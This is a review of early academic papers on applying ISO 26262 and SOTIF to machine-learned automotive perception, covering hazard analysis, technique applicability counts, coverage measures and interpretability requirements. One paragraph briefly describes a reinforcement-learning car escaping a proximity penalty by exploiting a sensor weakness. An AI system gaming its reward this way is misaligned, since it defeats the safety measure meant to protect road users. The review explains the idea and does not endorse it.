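# Early academic mappings of machine learning onto ISO 26262 and SOTIF, 2016 to 2020

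## ISO 26262, SOTIF and the first papers to test them against machine learning

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Carmakers and their suppliers follow it when they develop electrical and electronic systems whose malfunction could hurt someone, and Part 6 sets the requirements for software. The engineers who wrote it had programmed software in mind. By the mid-2010s the industry also wanted software that learns its behaviour from examples, especially to recognise what is in camera images. Between 2016 and 2020 a small group of researchers examined ISO 26262, and then its newer companion document on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), to find out how much of each still worked for machine learning.

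In some emergency braking systems, a learned component determines whether each image from a camera behind the windscreen contains a pedestrian, and the brake acts on the result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a complete safety case for the learned component of one such system.

### From a hazard to a software requirement

Work under ISO 26262 begins with the hazard analysis and risk assessment described in Part 3. Engineers list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) gives two hazards for an emergency brake: hitting an obstacle because the car cannot stop in time, and braking for an object that is not there. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by a malfunction, so at this stage the engineers consider causes such as a dead sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a bug.

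They then rate each hazardous event on three scales: how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in that situation, and how well the driver or anyone else could avoid the harm. The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. Only an event with the worst rating on all three scales reaches D. Events below A get the label QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

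For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal, for instance that the car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how they refine this goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements. The goal takes the ASIL of its hazard, and every requirement below it inherits that level unless the engineers have divided it among redundant elements using a procedure in Part 9. At the lowest level, a requirement on the detector might be to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres, an example Salay and Czarnecki use.

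An ASIL prescribes how rigorously software must be developed but does not set a permitted error rate. Salay and Czarnecki state the underlying principle that if software is developed with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from its failures will be acceptable. Developers therefore do not have to measure how often the program is wrong. This approach fits awkwardly with a pedestrian detector, because its developers know roughly how often it errs from their first test run and do not expect the error rate to reach zero.

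Software development follows the V model. In the first edition of Part 6, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the left arm of the V runs from the specification of software safety requirements (Clause 6) through architectural design (Clause 7) to the design and implementation of units (Clause 8). A unit is the smallest piece that engineers test on its own. The right arm consists of unit testing (Clause 9), which checks the code against the unit design; integration and testing (Clause 10), which checks the assembled parts against the architecture; and verification of the software safety requirements (Clause 11), which checks the finished software against those requirements. On the left arm, engineers also verify each design against the specification one level above it. For the detector, this means someone must first write down what a correct detection is. The results become evidence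 in a safety case, or assurance case, a written argument that lets an assessor trace a piece of software back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

Part 6 uses tables to set out which methods are recommended at each ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in them. The methods are design and coding practices to prevent faults, verification and testing methods to find them, and fault-tolerance mechanisms to stop the remaining faults from causing a failure. Each method has a rating for every ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation either way. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the error-handling table as a sample. Graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced function running after a fault, has a "+" at ASIL A and B and a "++" at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy has an "o" at A and B, a "+" at C and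 a "++" at D. The other two mechanisms in the table, static recovery and error-correcting codes, have a "+" at every ASIL.

Salay and colleagues treat the "++" for redundancy as a requirement for ASIL D items. The rule at the front of Part 6 is looser. Where a table numbers its entries 1, 2, 3, developers apply all of them as recommended for the ASIL. Where it numbers them 1a, 1b, 1c, as the error-handling table does, developers choose a suitable combination, prefer the methods with higher marks, and justify the choice. They may use an unlisted method if they can give a rationale for it. They may also depart from a requirement if someone has assessed their reasons. So a trained model is not outside the standard just because a method makes no sense for it, but the developer has to justify leaving that method out.

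### What SOTIF adds

Even when the camera and processor work and the software runs exactly as built, the detector can still miss a man in a wheelchair on a winter afternoon with the sun low over the road. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. The missed detection falls outside that assumption because it happened without any malfunction.

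SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour caused by what ISO calls functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as a failure to specify that a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian. A performance insufficiency means that the technology cannot meet a requirement, for example because the camera or the algorithm fails to pick out a dark figure against the glare of a low sun. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two kinds as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Either may do no harm for years until a triggering condition, such as the low sun, exposes it. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car has an emergency brake. In the introduction, ISO names machine learning as a technology to which these causes are especially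 relevant.

The procedure has a different shape as well. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, point out that SOTIF does without the V model as its organising scheme and sorts situations into four groups. Two things decide where a scenario belongs: whether it leads to hazardous behaviour, and whether the developers know about it. Early papers mostly write "safe" and "unsafe" for what the 2022 standard calls "not hazardous" and "hazardous". For the pedestrian detector the groups might look like this:

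| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crossing in daylight, tested many times | Area 2: low sun, which testers have seen defeat the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival costume that no tester thought of and the detector would handle | Area 3: a person half hidden behind a loaded bicycle, never tested, whom the detector would miss |

When a test drive reveals the loaded bicycle, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If the developers then improve the sensor, retrain the model or restrict the function to conditions it can handle, the scenario moves to area 1. Some scenarios will always stay in area 3, and the argument for release has to allow for them. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that under ISO 21448 developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly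 and use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. They also caution that the size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often each one occurs and how severe the outcome is, so one common way of missing a pedestrian can carry more risk than a hundred rare cases.

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* notes that this analysis does not use ASILs. Developers work towards an acceptance criterion, which can be a number. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises an example from an annex to the SOTIF document. Field data give the probability of a rear-end collision in cars without automatic emergency braking. The hazardous event that the new braking system might cause must be less probable than that.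 Developers use this figure to calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need at each speed limit, and repeat the cycle until the estimated risk is acceptable.

The SOTIF draft that Salay and Czarnecki had in 2018 contained no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262. It covered performance limits in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle tests, but had no requirements for how to develop the software. They therefore focused on ISO 26262, although the missed wheelchair is a SOTIF problem.

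### The editions, and a warning about clause numbers

The first edition of Part 6 dates from November 2011 and covers passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), replaced it in December 2018 and added trucks, buses and motorcycles. It is still current. ISO confirmed it in 2024, marked it for revision in July 2025, and now has a working draft of its successor.

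SOTIF first appeared in January 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a provisional document that ISO issues quickly to meet demand and must turn into a standard or withdraw within six years. This one mainly covered emergency systems and driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human still supervises the driving. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it on 30 June 2022, widening the scope to levels 1 to 5 and adding a clause on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the function. That edition is still current, and ISO is reviewing it. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

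The early papers cite the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki dated their report 3 August 2018, four months before the second edition came out. In that edition, the main clauses of Part 6 kept their numbers, but ISO restructured their contents. Clause 9 changed from "Software unit testing" to "Software unit verification", Clause 11 changed from "Verification of software safety requirements" to "Testing of the embedded software", and the rules for reading the tables moved from 4.2 to 4.3. A requirement that a 2018 paper cites as 6.4.8 may therefore have a different text in a current copy. The SOTIF vocabulary also changed, from "triggering events" in 2019 to "triggering conditions" in 2022.

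### How a supervised model learns

The detector is trained by supervised learning. People collect images and label each one as containing a pedestrian or not. Delseny and colleagues write such a training set as S = {xᵢ, uᵢ}, where xᵢ is an image and uᵢ is its label. The developers choose a family of functions h_θ, typically a neural network with a fixed layout and a very large number of adjustable parameters θ. Training searches for the θ that minimises a loss function, which measures how far the outputs h_θ(xᵢ) are from the labels uᵢ across the whole set. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The developers then run candidate models on a second set of labelled images, the validation set, to compare settings and choose a model. They estimate that model's error rate on new images from its mistakes on a third set, the test set, which they did not use for training or selection.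 The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble what the detector will encounter on the road.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error that can remain even when the training code has no bugs. The best function in the chosen family may differ from the true one (approximation error). The training set is only a sample of the scenes the camera will record (estimation error). And the search may miss the best θ (optimisation error).

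The word "validation" causes confusion between machine learning engineers and safety engineers. Machine learning engineers use it to mean choosing among models with held-out data, halfway through development, while safety engineers use it to mean showing, near the end, that the complete vehicle meets its safety goals.

### The papers

Researchers were already studying how to certify neural networks in 1996, when Bedford, Morgan and Austin defined general requirements for how any safety standard should treat them. In 2007 Kurd, Kelly and Austin published criteria that a neural network would have to meet in a safety case.

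Spanfelner and colleagues examined ISO 26262 for driver assistance in 2012 and doubted that anyone can fully specify a pedestrian. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) listed learning algorithms among five obstacles to testing by the V model. Researchers at the University of Waterloo took up Spanfelner's doubt, and their two studies, from 2017 and 2018, examined the text of the standard in the most detail. Burton and colleagues, also in 2017, started from the safety case.

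After the SOTIF document came out in January 2019, researchers began to consider it as well as ISO 26262. That month, Borg, Englund and colleagues published a review of methods for verifying deep neural networks. Both also worked with Henriksson, whose group presented a first version of its study later in 2019. In December 2019, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* compared the hazard analyses of the two standards. A white paper by Delseny and colleagues, whose first version appeared in June 2020, considered the automotive standards alongside those for railways and aircraft.

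| Date | Authors or title | Affiliation | Question asked | Part of the standard examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Koopman and Wagner | Carnegie Mellon University; Edge Case Research | Where does V-model testing run into difficulty with autonomous vehicles? | V model of ISO 26262 |
| 2017 | Salay and colleagues | University of Waterloo | Which areas of the standard does machine learning affect? | ISO 26262, Parts 3 and 6 |
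| 2017 | Burton and colleagues | Bosch | What safety case does automated driving with learned components need? | Safety case |
| August 2018 | Salay and Czarnecki | University of Waterloo | Which software requirements apply to a trained model, and which are missing? | ISO 26262, all of Part 6 |
| January 2019 | Borg and colleagues | RISE, Blekinge Institute of Technology, QRTECH, AB Volvo | How can engineers verify and validate deep neural networks in cars? | ISO 26262 in general |
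| 2019, extended later | Henriksson and colleagues | Semcon, Gothenburg and Chalmers, RISE, Volvo Cars, QRTech | How well can a monitor spot images unlike the training data? | ISO/PAS 21448 |
| December 2019 | *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* | Texas A&M University, NVIDIA | Which machine learning techniques can support established safety engineering? | Hazard analysis in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 |
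| June 2020, revised 2021 | Delseny and colleagues | IRT Saint Exupéry with industrial partners | What properties should a system with machine learning have before certification? | ISO 26262 and SOTIF, beside rail and aviation standards |

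## Which ISO 26262 software requirements fail for a trained model

In 2017 Salay and colleagues reviewed the ten parts of ISO 26262 for areas that deal with software components and in which a learned component needs different treatment from a programmed one. They found five. Hazard identification is in Part 3, and the other four are in Part 6: faults and failure modes, the use of training sets, the level of the software at which developers use machine learning, and the recommended techniques.

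Salay and colleagues thought the standard's definition of a hazard was too narrow for cars that do part of the driving, because it covers only malfunctions. The standard already treats a driver's failure to watch an automatic system as foreseeable misuse. But a driver who seldom steers also loses skill and may respond badly when the system needs help, even though nothing has malfunctioned and the driver has not misused anything. Salay and colleagues proposed widening the definition to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle. A note in the standard could support this proposal, since it restricts the definition to ISO 26262 and gives "potential source of harm" as the general one. Gradual loss of skill also does not fit neatly among the performance limits and misuse that Salay and Czarnecki assigned to SOTIF in 2018.

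They thought some strange behaviours needed no new definition. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns from rewards and penalties. A car trained this way might escape the penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it no longer registers how close it is. The existing rules cover this because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward function.

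Older catalogues of neural-network faults include some conventional software faults. If a neuron in a running network randomly changes its connections, for example, the cause is a fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning, and Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to require tools designed to find them. One example they gave is a method by Chakarov and colleagues for tracing misclassifications back to bad training data. Salay and colleagues saw no new failure modes, however, because these faults all lead to a wrong output for some input, and most programs fail in the same way.

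They objected that a training set, as a set of examples, cannot replace the complete specification that the V model assumes. They also recommended using machine learning only inside individual components. That recommendation set the scope of their best-known result, a count of techniques.

### The 2017 count

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 and sorted the 34 that apply to a single unit into three groups. Techniques in the "Ok" group, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, work on a trained model unchanged, mostly because they are black-box techniques, which ignore how the component works inside. Techniques in the "Adapt" group need some modification. For example, a walk-through, in which colleagues go through a program together step by step, cannot proceed as usual on a neural network because nobody can read it. Techniques in the "N/A" group, such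 as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, make sense only for program code.

About 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques fell into the "N/A" group, and the share hardly changed among only the recommended or only the highly recommended techniques. A significant part of the list carried over unchanged, including a fairly high share of the highly recommended techniques. But those figures varied a lot between ASILs, and most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged to the lower levels. The average therefore overstates how well the techniques carry over for the most dangerous functions.

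The 2018 report lists 83 methods, including eight topics for coding guidelines. The earlier count almost certainly left these eight out, because without them the total is 75 and the six groups of methods for designing, verifying and testing units still add up to 34. Ten of the 34 are design principles for source code. If all ten fail, at least 29 per cent of the unit-level methods fail.

Salay and colleagues attributed these failures to the standard's bias towards imperative programming languages such as C and Java, in which the programmer writes a sequence of commands. The same bias hinders functional and logic programming, which are mature and unrelated to neural networks. The researchers proposed that the standard describe each technique by its intent and maturity. For example, giving every variable its own name prevents confusion that could hide a bug, so the standard could require "accepted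 clarity increasing" techniques and let the developer choose which to use.

Developers could already use an unlisted method if they gave a rationale for it. Wording requirements by intent would spare them from arguing each time that a rule about variable names is pointless for a network, but it would not tell them what to do instead. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki themselves observed that most good practice in machine learning had not yet been agreed on or written down, so few techniques could be called accepted. Assessors have nevertheless come to reason from intent. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk for the certification company exida, lists seven techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models and gives the objective of each.

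### Clause 5: coding guidelines

In the 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki analysed the text of the requirements rather than giving a count. They restated each affected requirement, interpreted it for a trained model, judged how far it applied and looked for gaps. They discussed fourteen existing requirements, amended three of them and added twelve new ones. Official documents have since included similar analyses. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has an annex with a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) discusses how far IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262, applies to AI.

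Clause 5 covers preparation for software development, including the choice of programming language. The language needs an unambiguous definition, support for real-time operation and error handling, and constructs that keep a program modular. Coding guidelines have to cover any of these criteria that the language doesn't meet. The eight guideline topics are low complexity, language subsets, strong typing, defensive implementation, established design principles, unambiguous graphical representation, style guides and naming conventions. All eight help programmers avoid mistakes and help others read the result.

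Nobody writes a trained model line by line, so Salay and Czarnecki found the standard's coding guideline topics not directly relevant. Real-time support and error handling still matter, but the platform that runs the model has to provide them. Low complexity, clear diagrams and sensible names also make software easier to understand, so their report proposes that developers instead prefer a type of model with the same qualities. They also added a decision gate to this clause, under which developers use machine learning only where ordinary programming will not do.

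The ISO 26262 guidelines still apply in full to the conventional code around the model, such as a routine that resizes camera images before the pedestrian detector receives them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the same division in current practice. AI models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional pre-processing component stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

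### Clauses 6 and 7: requirements and architecture

Under Clause 6, developers write safety requirements for every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. This can reduce the work for a detector that draws a box around each object and names the object. If only the position of the box matters for safety, the naming function does not need the same rigour. Developers cannot supply a complete specification for the positioning function, so Salay and Czarnecki used a partial specification and a set of data requirements instead. They also extended the verification of requirements to check that the two together adequately cover the possible inputs.

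Four methods for deriving test cases still apply to a trained model almost unchanged, although they come from Clause 9. Engineers analyse the requirements, divide the inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, examine the boundaries between classes, and guess from experience where errors will occur. None of these methods requires looking inside the component. The report applies them to the whole data set, not only to the test cases, provided that a partial specification exists. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, still includes an appropriate combination of the four among the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements for verification.

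In Clause 7, Salay and Czarnecki examined only the mechanisms for detecting and handling errors. They found that these generally work as well around a learned component as a programmed one, except for plausibility checks, data error checks and external monitors, which can detect only what the partial specification covers.

### Clause 8: unit design and verification

Developers must describe the design of each unit in a suitable notation, so that whoever implements or tests it has the necessary information. Developers can meet this requirement for a trained model, because machine learning engineers already use prose, informal sketches, diagrams of network layers and formulas for the loss function, though the diagrams follow no standard.

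Part 6 prescribes ten design principles, including one entry and one exit point per subprogram, initialisation of variables, limited use of pointers, no unconditional jumps and no recursion. They are meant to produce eight properties, which Salay and Czarnecki divide into two groups. Correct order of execution, consistent interfaces and correct data and control flow prevent faults. Simplicity, readability, robustness, ease of modification and testability make the implementation easier to interpret. All eight properties would be desirable in a trained model, but the ten principles do little to produce them in one. Salay and Czarnecki offer no replacement list and call the absence of accepted principles a gap in safety assurance.

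After design comes verification of the unit, for which Part 6 has eight methods. For most of them the report could name a counterpart:

| Method | Use on a program | Possible use on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Colleagues go through the code together | Only if people can interpret the model |
| Inspection | Reviewers examine the code for defects | Only if people can interpret the model |
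| Semi-formal verification | Engineers combine formal techniques with others, such as testing | Search efficiently for inputs that produce a wrong output |
| Formal verification | Engineers prove that the code meets its specification | Prove that the model meets the partial specification |
| Control flow analysis | Engineers trace the order in which instructions can run | Analyse the structure of a decision tree |
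| Data flow analysis | Engineers trace how values pass through the code | Analyse how values pass through a network |
| Static code analysis | A tool examines the code without running it | Check properties of the network with a solver, or obtain explanations of its outputs |
| Semantic code analysis | Engineers translate the code into an equivalent form that tools can analyse | Translate the model in the same way |

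Walk-throughs and inspections fail because the detector's behaviour lies in a very large number of weights, and a reviewer who reads them learns nothing about how it recognises pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki add that everyone is an expert on what a pedestrian looks like, so reviewers could spot bad logic even without a written specification if they could follow the model's reasoning. Salay and colleagues had noted in 2017 that retraining a network, even on the same data, can give it a quite different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments.

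In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), the preprint of their review, Borg and colleagues singled out inspection and code coverage as the requirements that need special treatment. They thought it evident that some process requirements cannot apply to a trained unit, and cited as a precedent that ISO 26262 already exempts model-based development from some of its requirements.

Some of the counterparts in the table are much more mature than others. The solver was a 2017 tool by Katz and colleagues for checking properties of deep networks. Salay and Czarnecki describe the work on formal verification as early proposals. *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (2020) surveys individual techniques of this kind and still calls it a challenge to show that a system with machine learning reaches the necessary safety integrity.

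Some counterparts also serve a different purpose from the original technique. According to O'Brien, the objective of static code analysis is to confirm that developers followed a coding standard. A solver that verifies a network's outputs does not check this, though it may produce stronger evidence about behaviour. A technique can have several intents, and a substitute may preserve only one of them. The 2017 proposal to write requirements by intent does not address this problem.

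### Clause 9: unit tests and code coverage

Part 6 has five methods for testing a unit. In a requirements-based test, engineers check whether the unit meets its specification. This works for a learned component only for the behavior that its partial specification covers. Interface tests and resource usage tests carry over directly, since a network exchanges data with other software and uses memory and processor time like any program. In a back-to-back comparison, engineers feed the same inputs to a design model and to the code made from it and compare the outputs. This method does not carry over directly, because a neural network usually has no separate design model.

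Fault injection tests how a unit behaves when something inside it goes wrong. In a program, engineers might corrupt a variable. The method also applies to a trained network, where they can randomly alter weights and observe the outputs, although each type of model needs its own way of injecting faults. The faults must be injected after training to count as a test, because disturbing a network during training is a common way to improve its performance on new data.

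ISO 26262 requires unit tests to show, among other things, that the unit achieves its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that, at every ASIL, each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. If a detector errs on 1 per cent of 10,000 test images, that means assessing a hundred failures. A very low failure rate would be acceptable for hardware, because nobody can eliminate random hardware failures. In conventional software, programmers can remove every error that a known test case reveals, but retraining a learned component to correct its result on one image may cause an error on another.

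The report tries to accommodate this by basing the highest acceptable error rate on the safety requirements and their ASIL. An ASIL sets no such rate, so developers have to find the number elsewhere. Hawkins shows how they might do this for a stop-sign detector. The analysis starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and accounts for the car's stopping distance and the number of frames it needs to respond safely. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95 per cent of frames in which a stop sign stands within 80 metres on the planned path, so a single missed frame no longer counts as a violation. O'Brien quotes a note in ISO/PAS 8800 that confirms this change by stating that the analysis of requirements for machine learning relies on statistical tests.

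O'Brien lists unit testing among the techniques that do not apply directly, whereas the 2018 report found it generally applicable. The disagreement is mostly about what a unit is. Salay and Czarnecki treated the whole trained model as one unit. O'Brien describes unit testing as a check on the building blocks of the software, and the blocks inside a network have no specified behaviour of their own to test. ISO now has an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks.

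#### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

Engineers use structural coverage to measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. If tests derived from the requirements never reach some part of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes, such as the "yes" and "no" of an if-statement, that occur during the tests.

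Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Suppose a program brakes if an object is close and the car is moving. Three cases are enough: close and moving, moving but not close, and close but not moving. The program brakes only in the first case, so comparing it with each of the others isolates the effect of one condition.

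A typical neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can give complete statement coverage without testing whether the network detects pedestrians. The important decisions are encoded in the weights, which statement coverage does not measure.

Salay and Czarnecki find that branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to decision trees and forests, because a tree consists of explicit decisions. For deep networks, they point to two substitutes that were very new at the time. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues proposed in 2017, counts a neuron as covered if at least one test input activates it beyond a chosen threshold. Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC in 2018 to check whether a change in one neuron can by itself affect a neuron in the next layer.

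The report accepts these measures as achieving the intent of code coverage, but gives no evidence that they do. A reviewer can read a program instruction that never runs and ask which requirement it serves, but cannot ask the same of an inactive neuron, which generally corresponds to no requirement. The report also does not establish whether tests with high neuron coverage find more faults.

Salay and Czarnecki added a requirement that any test cases developers create in response to low coverage must comply with the data requirements. Otherwise, a team could raise its coverage with images that no camera on the road would record. They also kept the rule that the test environment should match the target environment as closely as possible. They considered this rule more important for a learned component, because training may fit the model to peculiarities of the place or equipment that supplied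 the data.

### The impact score

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the verification and testing in Part 6 depends on two things that a learned component may lack: a specification, and an implementation that people can interpret. For each ASIL, a, they calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method is still applicable under the given condition and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is the degree of recommendation at ASIL a, with 1 for recommended and 2 for highly recommended. The published figures are averages over the four ASILs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

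| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 (0.0) | 0.52 (0.03) |
| Specification available, implementation not interpretable | 0.26 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.01) |

Without a specification, about half of each category remains. Without interpretability, verification loses about three quarters, but testing is barely affected because testers mostly need to know only the inputs and outputs. A pedestrian detector built as a deep network lacks both a complete specification and interpretability, and the report has no score for that combination. A method that fails when one is missing will also fail when both are, so the scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

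The table of error-handling mechanisms is small enough to show the calculation by hand. The paper did not score these four mechanisms and treated them all as applicable to learned components. Suppose a team has no second, independent detector and so cannot use parallel redundancy. C(m) is then 0 for redundancy and 1 for the other three. A mechanism with no recommendation at a given ASIL gets a weight of 0.

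| Mechanism | C(m) | R at ASIL A | R at ASIL B | R at ASIL C | R at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graceful degradation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correcting codes for data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **S(a)** | | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The average score across the four ASILs is 0.87, although the team has lost one mechanism in four. Redundancy has no weight at ASIL A and B, so losing it doesn't lower the score there, but at ASIL D it removes a third of the total. The score therefore measures the share of recommendation weight that remains, not the share of methods, and Salay and Czarnecki are slightly imprecise when they conclude that half the methods disappear without a specification. The standard deviation is 0.14 in this example but never exceeds 0.03 in their results,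 so their averages represent all four levels fairly.

The weak point is C(m), the judgement of whether a method is applicable. The weights come from the standard, but this judgement comes from the paper and can only be yes or no. A requirements-based test counts in full whether the requirements cover most of the detector's behaviour or almost none of it, and a research prototype counts as much as an established tool. Even the weights, R(m, a), record what a committee recommended for programs, which may differ from what finds faults in a trained model. So 0.97 for testing means that testers can still carry out nearly all the recommended methods on a model they cannot interpret, not that the tests will find 97 per cent of the faults they would find in a program.

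The score also cannot account for developers' choice among alternative methods in a table. Losing one method may do no harm, or it may remove the only one that suited their system. The figures are most useful for comparing the two obstacles.

### New requirements on interpretability

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it arrives at its output. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a Bayesian network for weather forecasts, a diagram of linked probabilities whose nodes stand for variables such as temperature and type of precipitation. A meteorologist can object to a link in it. The units of a neural network don't stand for named variables like these. Even simple types of model can become opaque. A decision tree is easy to follow with five inputs but practically impossible to follow with thousands. More expressive models, which can represent more complicated relationships,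 are usually harder to interpret.

Reviewers need interpretability, and engineers may also need to understand a model to make sense of the results of a formal proof or static analysis tool. Three of the twelve new requirements address interpretability.

**MLMS1** requires developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that is expressive enough to implement the function correctly. If they choose a less interpretable one, they must justify it in the safety case. A team that could use a small decision tree would thus have to justify using a deep network. The rule has less effect on recognising pedestrians in images, because the team can argue that no simpler model performs well enough. The report provides no scale for comparing the interpretability of two models, and developers often have to train several to learn how much expressiveness they need.

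According to Hawkins, the corresponding requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 is to justify that the chosen AI technologies and methods can fulfill the safety requirements. In Hawkins's example, the developers choose YOLO, a well-known type of object detector, because engineers have used it successfully for automated driving. They start from a network developed for an autonomous truck to save training effort. They then select the candidate with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms from those that meet the performance and robustness requirements. The reasons they record for their choices do not include interpretability.

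**MLFS1** concerns features, the properties of the input on which a model bases its output. Developers must analyse the model to show that every feature it uses has a causal relation to the output. Salay and Czarnecki give the average pixel value of an image as an unacceptable feature for a pedestrian detector, even if it correlates strongly with pedestrians in the data. This could happen if most of the images with pedestrians were taken on bright days. The detector would score well on test images from the same collection but miss people after dark.

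When engineers choose the features themselves, they can check them one by one. A deep network forms its own features during training, so engineers first have to find out what those are. The report suggests LIME, a tool that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. For an image, LIME hides different patches, records how the model's output changes and estimates how much each patch contributed. LIME measures only what influences the model, so an expert must then judge whether the important patches are causally relevant. It also explains one prediction at a time, while MLFS1 covers all features, so sensible explanations for a hundred images do not rule out a bad feature that matters only in another image.

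**MLTE1** extends the same concern to testing by requiring developers to analyse test results and validate why each test passed or failed. If the detector correctly reports a pedestrian because of the zebra crossing under the person's feet, the test passes, but the detector may still miss someone who steps out between parked cars. Salay and Czarnecki class a pass for the wrong reason as unintended functionality, which code coverage should also help to reveal. As one possible approach, they cite Koopman and Wagner's suggestion that a component report its reasoning along with its output.

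The report distinguishes introspective explanations, which describe the process that produced the output, from justifications, which a second model has learned to write in the way a person might defend the answer. When the network detects a pedestrian, for example, a justification might mention the person's legs and head even though the network responded to the zebra crossing. Salay and Czarnecki reject justifications as a basis for assurance, although they may be easier to understand.

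MLMS1 is in tension with MLFS1 and MLTE1. It allows a team to give up interpretability when the function needs an expressive model, as pedestrian detection does. The other two requirements then require the team to explain the model's features and test results, using methods that the report describes as the subject of active research. The report does not specify what should happen if those methods prove inadequate.

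Hawkins's example relies on evidence about behaviour. The testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images of road signs until the detector's mean average precision falls below the required 0.90. This score reflects missed signs, false alarms and misplaced boxes. The chosen model meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. An assessor learns from this how much haze the detector tolerates, but not which features of a sign it uses.

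## Why perception functions lack a complete specification

The haze test on road signs works only because a person has already looked at each image and marked whether it contains a sign. The left arm of the V model needs a written requirement that also covers images nobody has looked at, so that engineers can check each design against it. Nobody has managed to write such a requirement for a pedestrian detector, and the early papers are unclear about whether anybody could.

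### A break in the V model

The argument goes back to *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch. They describe development as a stack of system models, each of which maps the system's inputs to its outputs (f: I → O) and adds detail to the model above. To get from one model to the next, engineers need knowledge about the world that the upper model does not contain. The paper calls this knowledge a deductive model.

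One safety goal for an emergency brake is that it must not activate unintentionally. An engineer might refine this into a requirement not to brake unless the system has detected an obstacle, which already assumes a meaning for "unintentionally". The engineer must then define what counts as an obstacle and how one appears to a radar or a camera.

For antilock brakes and stability control, physics supplies a deductive model complete enough to show that a design is safe. For object recognition, engineers have only samples, and even thousands of hours of classified driving video contain a tiny part of what a car may meet. Spanfelner and colleagues call a deductive model of this kind underspecified. Engineers tune a function until it fits the samples, but the fit may not extend beyond them. The paper illustrates this with a straight line that passes close to a few points on a sine curve. No slope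 or intercept will make the line follow the rest of the curve.

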